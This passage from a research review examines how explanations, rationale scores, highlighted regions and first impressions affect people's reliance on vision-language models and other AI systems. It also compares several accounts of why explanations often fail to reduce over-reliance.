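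0.98 ÷ (0.01 + 0.98 + 0.72) = 0.57

The product of the two scores is about 0.29, which suggests that the user should doubt the answer. The low Contrastiveness is especially useful, because the rationale mentions the clock but not the time it shows, which would have settled the question. The same rationale scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on three older measures, which are based only on the text.

Neither score tests faithfulness. The scores are useful to the extent that wrong answers tend to come with inaccurate or indecisive rationales.

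### What the scores did for users

He and colleagues tested the scores on answers from LLaVA-1.5, a small open VLM from 2023. They chose 100 everyday questions, half of which the VLM had answered correctly. Online participants saw the question, the answer and the rationale, but not the picture, and judged whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to assess. Each condition had 30 participants, who each judged ten answers, earning 10 cents for every right judgement and losing 10 cents for every wrong one.

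Some participants saw a single percentage, which was the product of the two scores. Others saw a random number with the same label. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Each condition had 150 judgements of wrong answers and 150 of right ones.

| | Rationale only | With a random score | With the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 91 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 44 | 50 | 69 |
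| Unsure about a wrong answer | 15 | 24 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted | 118 | 104 | 122 |
| Right answers rejected | 21 | 27 | 13 |
| Unsure about a right answer | 11 | 19 | 15 |
| Accuracy, leaving out "unsure" | 59.1% | 59.9% | 70.2% |

The product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, by 15.4 points, from 60.7 to 45.3 per cent. But the random score also cut over-reliance by 10 points. It made people doubt every answer more, so they also accepted fewer right answers and their accuracy hardly changed. About two-thirds of the product's effect on over-reliance might have come from showing any number that was often low. The gain in accuracy is better evidence for the product, because participants who saw it rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

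Each score helped less by itself than the product of the two. Accuracy was 62.9 per cent with Visual Fidelity, 64.1 with Contrastiveness, and 66.4 when participants saw both as separate numbers. The wording of the label hardly mattered. With the product, accuracy was between 67.5 and 70.2 per cent whether the screen described it as a measure of accurate image details, of ruling out other choices, or of general confidence. With Contrastiveness, accuracy was 5 points higher under the general label than under its own, but that difference could easily be chance with groups of this size.

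Participants did better when the Visual Fidelity number was replaced with a list of up to two claims that the checking model had confirmed and up to two that it had not. Accuracy rose from 62.9 to 68.6 per cent, and participants accepted 45.3 per cent of the wrong answers instead of 58.7. On a second set of questions, which blind people had asked about photographs they took with their phones, accuracy was 59.4 per cent with the rationale only, 64.7 with the number and 69.1 with the list. An analyst can also act on a list more easily than on a score such as 0.50, because an entry like "Not confirmed: a man is carrying a crate" indicates what to look for in the footage. Naming the rival answers that the rationale failed to rule out did not help, as accuracy was 61.3 per cent, compared with 64.1 with the Contrastiveness number.

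He and colleagues also showed users four kinds of score under the same label. They report that users were more accurate with better-calibrated scores, and that calibration explained about 60 per cent of the variation in user accuracy. Users averaged 70.2 per cent with the product, whose calibration error on these questions was 0.13, and 61.3 per cent with Visual Fidelity, whose error was 0.27. It makes sense that better calibration would help, but with only four data points, chance could produce a relationship this strong.

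### How far the gains would carry over

Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, whereas LLaVA-1.5 got about 30 per cent wrong on the full question set. If people had accepted and rejected answers at the same rates on the full set, their accuracy would have been about 70 per cent with only the rationale, no better than accepting every answer, and about 78 per cent with the product. The score would still help, but people might become less watchful when errors are rarer, and the experiment can't show how much. The participants were graduates in the US with no special knowledge of the material. They judged only ten answers each, so they had little time to learn when the score is misleading.

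The checking model can also make mistakes. Experts examined 210 of the generated questions and found that about 95 per cent were suitable and about 95 per cent of the answers were correct. These questions were about everyday photographs. A checking model would probably make more mistakes with dark video or overhead imagery, and an analyst without the image would have no way to notice them. When two experts judged whole rationales, their judgements agreed only moderately with either automatic score.

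A more basic problem with the set-up is that anyone able to run GPT-4o as the checker would have been more likely to get a correct answer by asking it the original question. GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of the full set of everyday questions correctly, compared with 70 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. The scores would be most valuable if a model could check answers from an equally good model. There is some evidence that it can, because the product was also higher on average for GPT-4o's own correct answers to the everyday questions than for its wrong ones. The pattern reversed on the blind users' questions, largely because the dataset counted valid answers as wrong. Nobody has yet shown users such scores for GPT-4o's answers.

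A simpler signal, the probability the model gave to its own answer, may also have been enough. For LLaVA-1.5 on the everyday questions, this probability had a calibration error of 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the product, but the researchers did not test the probability on users. On MMMU-Pro's harder academic questions, the error was 0.36 for the probability and 0.14 for the product, so the extra work of checking a rationale looks more worthwhile for difficult material.

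### Showing where on a page the answer came from

Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, built a system for questions about scanned documents, called CoExVQA. It works in three steps:

1. It makes a heat map of the parts of the page that are relevant to the question.
2. It uses that map to draw a box where it expects to find the answer.
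3. It cuts out the contents of the box, enlarges them and reads the answer from that crop alone.

The third step makes the box more closely linked to the answer than the boxes most VLMs write, because the system cannot read text outside the box in the final step. The heat map is less closely linked to the answer, because it influences where the box goes but doesn't block anything out.

This design reduces accuracy. The main version built on Pix2Struct, a document model from 2023, gave exactly the right answer to 34 per cent of questions on a standard test. On a measure that gives partial credit for similar text, it scored 0.43, while a version of Pix2Struct without the restriction, working at a higher resolution, scored 0.77. The main problem was finding the right region. A version of the system that was given the correct region scored 0.87.

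Misplaced boxes can help users spot wrong answers. On average, the box covered 70 per cent of the correct location when the answer was right and 13 per cent when it was wrong. If a user asks for a total and the box surrounds a signature, they can reject the answer without reading the rest of the page. But some answers are wrong even when the box is in the right place. In one example, the system boxed the correct figure for a year's spending on publications but read it as 10,646 instead of 10,596. A user would have to compare the digits to notice the error.

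Seventeen unpaid volunteers, mostly students, tested the explanations with the page in view. In the first part, each saw six answers, four right and two wrong. They judged 88 per cent of the right answers to be right and 9 per cent of the wrong ones (about three of 34 judgements), which is a very low rate of over-reliance. But that rate comes from just two wrong answers, which may have been easy to spot. There was also no group without explanations, so people who had only the page and the answer might have done equally well.

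In the second part, the volunteers saw the page, the heat map and the box but not the system's answer, and answered the question themselves. They were right 88 per cent of the time on the four examples that the system had answered correctly and 15 per cent of the time on the two that it had got wrong. Indrehus and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the explanations do not create false confidence, and the volunteers' confidence did drop, from 6.4 to 3.35 out of 7. But the volunteers could see the whole page and still rarely found the right answer on those two examples. Without a comparison group that saw no boxes, it is unclear whether the misplaced boxes drew them away from it or the two questions were simply hard.

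The volunteers gave 6 out of 7 to the statement that the box helped them verify answers, and 5.47 to the statement that the explanations helped them decide when to trust an answer. They rated the heat map lower, at 3.71 for whether it matched where they would look. They also gave 5.76 to the statement that they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong. Indrehus and colleagues cite this as evidence against blind trust, but it is only what people said they would do after a short session in which they knew that the researchers were evaluating explanations. It doesn't predict whether they would still double-check after processing hundreds of invoices in a day.

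### The difference that seeing the image makes

People can check an explanation against a picture only if they can see the picture. None of these experiments varied only whether participants could see it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants accepted about 9 per cent of CoExVQA's wrong answers when they could see the page and 61 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers when they could not see the picture, but the systems, questions and participants also differed.

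A follow-up study by He and colleagues shows more clearly how a rationale affects people who can't see the image. Participants saw the question and answer, then the rationale, and then one or more scores, and judged the answer at each stage. Across seven groups who judged LLaVA-1.5's answers, the average share of "unsure" responses fell from 71 to 24 per cent when the rationale appeared. Accuracy among judgements other than "unsure" was 59 per cent before and 60 per cent after. Out of every 100 judgements, right ones rose from about 17 to 46 and wrong ones from about 12 to 30. The rationales therefore made people more willing to judge the answers, with almost no gain in accuracy. Participants earned bonuses only at the last stage, so they may have taken less care before it. Still, rationales could easily have the same effect on an analyst who works from written summaries.

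The study also included Qwen2.5-VL (2025), the newest VLM whose answers people judged in any of these experiments. On the blind users' questions, rationales again removed most of the uncertainty. Accuracy rose from 60 to 66 per cent in one group and fell from 66 to 65 per cent in the other. Today's leading VLMs make fewer mistakes, but these experiments don't show whether people who see only the text are any better at finding the mistakes that remain.

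To check an answer about an image, viewers need to know what to look for. Kim and colleagues' workers could see the photograph of the bird but still accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, because they didn't know the species and couldn't learn them from the maps. Most of Yang and colleagues' participants probably couldn't have named the leaves either, but they could compare the new photograph with labelled ones. Similarly, if an analyst can't recognise a particular type of vehicle, a highlighted region would show which part to examine, but reference photographs of that type and its closest lookalikes would allow the analyst to check the answer.

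## Experiments with video review, first impressions and expertise

Nourani and colleagues tested how people's decisions are affected when an explanation of an AI's answer points to the right or wrong moment in a video. They used their own system, which answers yes-or-no questions about cooking videos.

### True explanations and mismatched ones

They recruited 160 online workers and analysed the results of 156. Each worker answered 20 queries, five about each of four videos, with no time limit. After every answer, the screen showed the correct one. The researchers chose the queries so that the system was right on 16 of the 20, because at its normal accuracy participants would have met fewer errors. There were four groups:

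- No AI (38 people): participants had only the query and the video player.
- Answers only (40): they also saw the system's answer.
- True explanations (38): they saw the answer, the marked segments and the system's scores for what each segment contained.
- Mismatched explanations (40): they saw the same answers, but with explanations that the system had produced for other queries. The researchers checked that none of these happened to highlight something useful.

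The researchers published the group averages only as charts, so the table gives the order that their statistical tests support.

| Group | Errors | Time per query | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | More than with true explanations | Longer than with true explanations | Not applicable |
| Answers only | More than with true explanations | Longer than with either kind of explanation | Close to 80% |
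| True explanations | Fewest | Shorter than with no AI or answers only | Highest |
| Mismatched explanations | Most | Shorter than with answers only | Lowest |

The system's answers alone did not significantly change errors or time. People were faster and more accurate with true explanations. Those given mismatched explanations made more errors than people with no AI, although the system was still right four times out of five.

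Nourani and colleagues conclude that mismatched explanations caused under-reliance, and the results support this. They also suggest that true explanations helped people recognise the system's errors, which is less certain. Errors can fall without anyone catching more of the system's mistakes, as three hypothetical users illustrate:

| Explanations | Right answers accepted (of 16) | Wrong answers accepted (of 4) | Total accepted | Queries answered correctly |
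|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 3 | 16 | 14 |
| True | 15 | 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Mismatched | 11 | 3 | 14 | 12 |

Agreement and errors differ in the same directions as in the experiment, but all three users accept three of the four wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that true explanations led people to accept more right answers, but not whether the explanations reduced over-reliance.

Nourani and colleagues suggest that the mismatched group was fast because people lost trust and quickly dismissed the system's answers, or because they lost motivation and rushed. People may instead have trusted the explanations too much. Someone who clicked on the marked segments, saw nobody cutting an orange and answered "no" would be quick but wrong, and would disagree with the system's correct "yes". People did rate the mismatched explanations as helpful less often than the true ones, but the difference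 was only just significant.

Participants then predicted the system's answers to 20 new queries without seeing any output. The groups did not differ measurably in how well they predicted or how accurate they thought the system was. They had probably learned little about its weaknesses from seeing four errors. The true explanations may have helped mainly by showing people where to look, which requires no understanding of the system.

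### Explanations that make no sense to people

The mismatched explanations were false, and many must also have looked absurd. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of absurd-looking explanations in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. Sixty students reviewed 40 photographs of cats and dogs, which a simulated classifier labelled with 70 or 95 per cent accuracy. Some students saw no explanation. Others saw boxes over telling features such as eyes, ears and paws, or boxes over the background and plain patches of fur. The researchers drew all the boxes by hand.

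Afterwards, students predicted whether the system would correctly label each of 50 new photographs. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected fewer successes than the other two groups, although the system had been equally accurate for all three. Students who had seen sensible boxes did not expect more successes than those who had seen no boxes. Students who had seen meaningless boxes also gave the lowest estimates of the system's percentage accuracy, but the difference was significant only in comparison with students who had seen no boxes. Each combination of accuracy and explanation had about ten students, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects.

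The researchers treat the lower expectations as underestimates, since the students had seen how often the system was right, but the students' caution was partly reasonable. A classifier that recognises cats by the grass behind them may fail on cats indoors. Nourani and colleagues point out that a box that looks strange can still accurately show what the system used. An analyst who sees such boxes should test the system on different material before deciding how far to rely on it.

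### Meeting strengths or weaknesses first

Early experience can also affect how people judge a system. Anchoring is the tendency for first information to keep influencing later judgements. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, studied it with a version of the cooking system that searches a set of videos. Students checked whether kitchen staff had followed nine rules, such as not using pineapples on more than three days a week, in 30 videos recorded over five days. Students chose an action, an object and a location, and the system sorted the videos into matches and non-matches.

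Four of the nine rules involved things that the system recognised well, four involved things that it often got wrong, and the ninth was an attention check. The system was more than 92 per cent accurate on each of the strengths that students later rated, according to the first report of the experiment, *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020). About half of the 110 students in the final analysis started with the strengths, and the rest started with the weaknesses. About half of each group saw explanations.

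Students who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer errors in judging the rules. The effect was modest, with order accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in errors. These students also underestimated the system's accuracy on its strengths more than the others did, and were less confident in their estimates. The two groups' estimates for its weaknesses did not differ. Among students given explanations, those who saw the weaknesses first reported using them less. Seeing a run of failures early therefore seems to have made students more careful, but also led them to underrate what the system did well.

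Explanations did not measurably reduce these effects. Students with explanations made about as many errors as those without, although they ran fewer searches for each rule. At the end, students predicted whether the system would match particular video frames to a query. Those with explanations were right 59.9 per cent of the time and those without 60.1 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But those with explanations were more confident. This gap was clear among students who had seen the system's weaknesses first, so explanations apparently reduced their doubt without improving their judgement.

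The group's later account is more favourable to explanations than these results justify. In 2022, Nourani, Roy and colleagues concluded in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* that explanations reduced over-reliance among people who had a good start and gave them more accurate mental models. Yet the paper's tests showed no effect of explanations on errors or on estimates of accuracy, in either order.

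The evidence for over-reliance is also indirect, because the researchers counted wrong verdicts on rules, not how often students accepted a wrong match. Tiredness is another possible explanation. Students who met the strengths first reached the troublesome rules at the end of the session, when they may have been less willing to check the videos than students who started with those rules.

The system's misses were harder to notice than its false matches because students usually had more non-matches than matches to check. Suppose the system finds pineapple on three days and misses it on a fourth. A student who opens the three matches will see a pineapple each time, with an accurate explanation, and wrongly conclude that the staff followed the rule. To find the error, the student would have to check the non-matches too.

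### Novices and people trained in entomology

People can react to early errors only if they notice them. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) therefore compared novices with people who had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects. The researchers recruited 116 participants and analysed data from 111. Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and related animals, each with a label and a highlighted region. A simulated classifier labelled 19 correctly (47.5 per cent) and 21 incorrectly. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the incorrect ones first. All participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

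| Group | Trust during the session | Estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, correct labels first | Started high and fell as errors appeared | Higher than the other trained group |
| Trained, wrong labels first | Started low and rose only slightly | Lower than the other trained group |
| Novices, either order | Stayed fairly high | Too high |

The trained participants who saw wrong labels first had the lowest average trust in the system of any group over the session. Only eight of these 27 people wrote afterwards that their trust had increased, although the system had been right on the last 19 photographs. Eleven expressed strong distrust. One noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. Of the 28 trained participants who saw correct labels first, 21 wrote that their trust had fallen.

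Nourani and colleagues see the falling trust as healthy adjustment and the persistently low trust as the result of a bad first impression. The first group's adjustment was easy, because anyone who knows insects should lose trust after 21 wrong labels in a row. The second group's caution is also easy to defend, because the system was wrong more often than right over the whole session, and nobody had explained why it had improved or whether the improvement would last. The order did affect trained people's judgement, since the two groups formed different opinions from the same 40 results, but the group with low trust was not necessarily the one that misjudged the system.

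The novices' high trust is the greater concern for over-reliance. Some of the photographs were easy, but novices often could not tell whether a label was right, so errors gave them little reason to change their minds. The experiment measured trust and estimates of accuracy, not decisions, so it can't show how many wrong labels novices would have acted on.

An entomologist on the research team, rather than a model, chose the highlighted regions. She marked the parts of each animal that she would use to identify it, even where the simulated label was wrong. A mislabeled butterfly could therefore have a sensible explanation that pointed to its wings. A real classifier that made the same mistake might have highlighted a leaf, which could have warned even a novice. The study shows how people responded when every explanation was plausible, including those for wrong labels, but not whether faithful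 explanations would help.

Everyone also saw these explanations. Without a comparison group that saw only the labels, we can't tell whether the explanations raised the novices' trust, strengthened the trained participants' first impressions or had no effect.

### Correcting a model's explanations

A newer study, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), found much weaker effects of order. It examined systems that let users correct explanations so that developers can use the corrections to improve the model. If early errors distorted the corrections, the model would learn from poor feedback.

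Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing a face. A box showed where a classifier had supposedly found the face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves, some exactly on the face, some partly over it and some elsewhere.

In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs. The boxes were correct 60 per cent of the time overall. Their accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second for one group, fell from 80 to 40 per cent for another, and stayed at 60 per cent for the third.

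| | Errors mostly early | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between participants' boxes and the faces | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, hard photographs | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rating of accuracy and trust (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

Agreement is the share of the model's box that the participant's final box covered. A participant who placed every box perfectly would still score 0.125, because half of the wrong boxes overlapped the face by a quarter. On hard photographs, people who saw most of the errors early scored closer to that figure, so they followed wrong boxes slightly less. On easy photographs, all the groups scored close to it. The effect was in the same direction as in the kitchen-rule experiment, but it was small and did not appear in the trust ratings.

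The second experiment, with 354 participants, tested whether impressions carried over to a new version of a model. Participants completed two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first, the model's accuracy was 40, 60 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. Participants then saw a five-second message saying that the model was learning from users' feedback. In the second session, everyone saw the same photographs and boxes, with 60 per cent correct. Average agreement was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, and trust ratings were also nearly identical across the groups. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they know that a model has changed.

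### Why the order effects differ

The tasks differed in how easily people could check the system. In the face task, participants had to look at every photograph and could fix a wrong box within seconds. In the kitchen task, they chose which videos to open, so a good first impression could lead them to check fewer. Pesenti and colleagues also stress that students in the kitchen experiment could not correct the system's output. An earlier experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, as Pesenti's group describes it, allowed corrections. Correcting the system lowered people's trust in it and their estimates of its accuracy, but the order of good and bad sessions did not affect trust.

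Accuracy changed far more in the insect study, from 0 to 100 per cent or the reverse, than in the face study, where it changed between 40 and 80 per cent within a session. Participants in the insect study also reported their trust eight times, compared with once per session in the face study. The repeated questions may have encouraged them to think about changes in the system.

These differences help reconcile the results. Order seems to matter more when users can recognise errors but don't have to check every answer, or when many errors occur in a row. This is an interpretation based on experiments with different participants and measures, and no experiment has varied these conditions together.

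### Analysts who use one tool for months

All of these sessions lasted about an hour or less. An analyst who reviews 50 recommendations a day from a system that is right 90 per cent of the time will encounter about 100 errors in a month of 20 working days, while participants in the cooking experiment encountered four. The analyst could therefore learn far more about the system's weaknesses if someone establishes which recommendations were wrong.

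First impressions will still differ by chance. If errors are independent and the system is right 90 per cent of the time, about 35 in 100 analysts will see no errors in their first ten recommendations, and about 7 will see at least three. At 98 per cent accuracy, about 82 in 100 will see none. More accurate systems therefore make a good start more common, and in the kitchen experiment people who had a good start made more errors. None of the experiments used a VLM, so the strength of the effect with current models is unclear.

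There is some evidence that first impressions last for several days. Nourani and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a study in which Tolmeijer and colleagues varied a system's accuracy across three sessions over six days. Early impressions affected trust in later sessions, particularly when the system was accurate in only one of the three. The system gave no explanations, and Nourani's group named long-term use with explanations as an open question.

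An early impression could fade as evidence builds up, or it could limit the evidence an analyst sees. Participants had to keep reviewing items until the session ended, but an analyst may be free to stop using a tool after a bad week and never learn that it performs better on other material. After a good week, the analyst may stop checking the footage and miss the errors that would have corrected the impression. Nourani and colleagues recommend guided training that shows mainly strengths, with some errors mixed in and explained. They did not test this training, but it would at least give every analyst a similar start.

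Months of use would help novices less if they never learned which answers were wrong. In the insect study, novices saw 21 wrong labels and still trusted the system. An analyst who knows vehicles well may be in the same position when a task involves ships. A specialist who regularly checked the system's answers and shared the results would give the analyst feedback on which ones were wrong.

The benefit of true video segments may last longer than the effects of order, because it does not depend on learning how the system works. It could also be greater with long recordings, where finding the relevant moment takes more time. But in the cooking experiment, one group saw only false explanations, which an analyst would probably notice within days. A working tool is more likely to point to the wrong moment only occasionally. Its users might then have good reason to rely on the segments, and be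 less prepared when a wrong one leads them to reject a correct answer.

Tools also change over months of use. In Pesenti and colleagues' study, participants knew that the model had supposedly changed, and their earlier experience hardly affected how they treated the new version. If a supplier changes a model without telling its users, analysts have no such cue and may keep applying what they learned about the old one. Announcing each update and giving analysts a few test cases with known answers would let them check whether the old weaknesses remain.

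## Why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance

Labelled photographs of leaves helped people reject a classifier's wrong suggestions, but people who saw heat maps on photographs of birds accepted more than half of another classifier's mistakes. Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations help in some tasks and not in others. Most of the supporting experiments used text, tables or mazes, so their findings may not apply to images.

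### Explanations that make people agree

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) started from a weakness in earlier studies. The AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. In one study, people judging whether reviews were fake were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. An explanation could therefore raise people's accuracy without helping them notice the AI's mistakes.

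Bansal's team chose three tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. In two, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the AI was right on 84 per cent of the 50 reviews. In the third, they answered 20 law school admission questions, and the AI was right on 65 per cent. The team recruited 1,626 online workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the law questions.

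On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time on their own, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw the phrases that supported the answer. No explanation produced a significant gain over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone on any task. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues call this blind trust. A common interpretation is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains.

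The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasons did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and participants learned the right answer after each review, so they may have become wary of the AI. Thirty per cent of those whose comments the researchers analysed said they mostly ignored it, compared with 11 per cent for the law questions.

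### Explanations that let people check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. But a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace lets the reader confirm where he was born without reading the rest.

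If users could verify every answer perfectly, they would accept the AI's right answers and work out the others themselves:

combined accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the AI's accuracy and h is the user's accuracy without AI help. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an image classifier is right 10 per cent of the time, and a user who is right 80 per cent of the time without it reaches 82 per cent with it. If the classifier were also right 80 per cent of the time, the user would reach 96 per cent. The formula assumes that users do as well on the images the AI gets wrong as on the rest, which is optimistic because blurred or dark images are hard for both.

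Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where they judged that it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence had been enough to achieve it without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. One of the 21 failures is Kim and colleagues' bird experiment, which had no group without explanations.

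*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the five successes. A system used Wikipedia to answer factual questions, and online workers accepted or rejected each answer. Half the answers were wrong. There were seven groups of 75 workers. Workers gained 15 cents for each right answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong answer they accepted.

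Workers who heard only the answer judged it correctly 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.1 per cent for those who also heard the system's confidence. Adding a spoken sentence of evidence raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent and cut the share of wrong answers that workers accepted from 40 to 34 per cent. Showing a whole paragraph on screen worked best, with 77.6 per cent accuracy and 30 per cent of wrong answers accepted. When workers heard the same paragraph read aloud, accuracy was only 70.4 per cent, not reliably better than with confidence alone.

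These figures probably make the evidence look somewhat more helpful than it is, because the researchers had removed questions where a right answer came with irrelevant text. The evidence could also mislead workers. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system wrongly answered Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a passage describing him as a Portuguese priest and friar. Many workers accepted the answer even though the passage did not mention adoption.

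### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In a simple version, which assumes that a check always reveals an error and leads to the right answer, checking is worthwhile when:

chance that the AI is wrong × value of a right answer > cost of checking

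If the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking an answer is worth 10 cents on average. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would make much effort for that.

The researchers tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

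| What the researchers varied | People | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with or without the path | 340 | The path reduced it in 50 × 50 mazes, but not measurably in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | 340 | Higher with directions, which were no better than the answer alone |
| How clearly the path showed its error | 286 | None when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
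| Payment of 1 or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | Lower with the higher payment |

Some participants appear in more than one of the first three rows. In a fifth study, 76 people assigned a higher monetary value to explanations that were easier to read or that came with harder mazes.

The results mostly support the account, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help in the middle-sized mazes too. The complete absence of over-reliance with the blue path is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 15 people saw that version and the software could colour the path only because it had information about where the path broke the rules. A real system with that information could correct its answer instead. Every wrong answer in these studies also came with a visible flaw, whereas a VLM can give a wrong answer with a reason that looks sound.

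If relying on the AI is a choice, it can be a sensible one. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If that person accepts one of the AI's rare errors, most researchers would count this as over-reliance, even though accepting its answers was a sound policy. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by what the user could reasonably expect, not by how each case turned out. The same reasoning suggests that people will check more accurate models less. If the error rate falls from 20 to 2 per cent, each check is a tenth as likely to find an error, so checking is less useful unless the remaining errors do more harm.

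### Where the accounts disagree

People did not accept more wrong answers with the written maze directions than with the AI's answer alone, so they do not treat every explanation as a sign of competence. González's group also found that on-screen evidence reduced acceptance of wrong answers and increased acceptance of right ones. Explanations therefore often lead to blind trust, but not always.

The written directions also show that making verification possible isn't enough. They contained everything needed to check the answer, but following them was slow, and people over-relied as much with them as without them. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree that depends partly on effort, which makes their account more realistic but harder to distinguish from the cost-benefit one. The payment experiment distinguishes the two accounts better, because people checked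 more when the reward rose, even though the explanations stayed the same.

The cost-benefit account explains the results for the beer reviews and the law questions less well. It implies that people will ignore an explanation that doesn't make checking easier, but in these tasks explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. Reading an explanation may feel like checking, so a person who finds a highlighted phrase convincing may not read the rest of the review. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar finding, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The effort of checking may therefore determine whether people check at all, while the persuasiveness of the explanation may matter most when they check it instead of the evidence.

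### Three questions about images

Suppose an aerial photograph shows 600 vehicles parked at a port, and the user asks whether one of them is a fire engine. The model answers yes and draws a box around a vehicle. Checking the box takes a second, whereas searching the photograph might take ten minutes, so the box saves effort like a highlighted path through a large maze. If the box contains a red lorry, the user can dismiss it but still doesn't know whether a fire engine is parked somewhere else. Had the model answered no, there would be no box to check. If the photograph showed only three vehicles, the box would save almost no effort.

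A highlight is much less useful if the question is whether a warehouse is still in use. Suppose the model answers yes and highlights two lorries beside the loading bay. The highlight may faithfully show what affected the answer, but someone could have abandoned the lorries there. To verify the answer, the user would need other evidence, such as photographs from other days, which the highlight doesn't make easier to get. But the lorries look like a good reason, so if the blind-trust account is right, users would be more likely to accept the answer whether or not the warehouse is in use. A highlight on an empty patch of sky might make the user reject the answer, but that could also be a mistake, because a model can reach a correct answer for a bad reason.

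In the third case, the user wants to know which of two similar types of radar a photograph shows, and the model highlights the antenna. The antenna's shape may be enough for a specialist to identify the radar but mean nothing to a newcomer. Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognise a right one. The newcomer could look up both types in a manual, but the cost-benefit account suggests that few will do so when they are busy and the model is usually right. Labelled photographs of both types would reduce the effort, which may be why such photographs worked for the leaves. Scores that measure how well a rationale matches the image could also save effort for users who can't see the image.

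### Whether people with AI outperform the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a separate meta-analysis in which AI advice improved performance but explanations added no further improvement.

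The average combines two different situations. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments used the same design for several tasks. The AI classified birds correctly 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 73, 55 and 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

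Over-reliance can't explain why people using a more accurate AI score lower than the AI alone, because someone who accepted all of its answers would match its score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2025) that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues call over-reliance the most frequent error in experiments. When the AI is more accurate than its users, an explanation that simply makes them agree with it can raise both their scores and their over-reliance.

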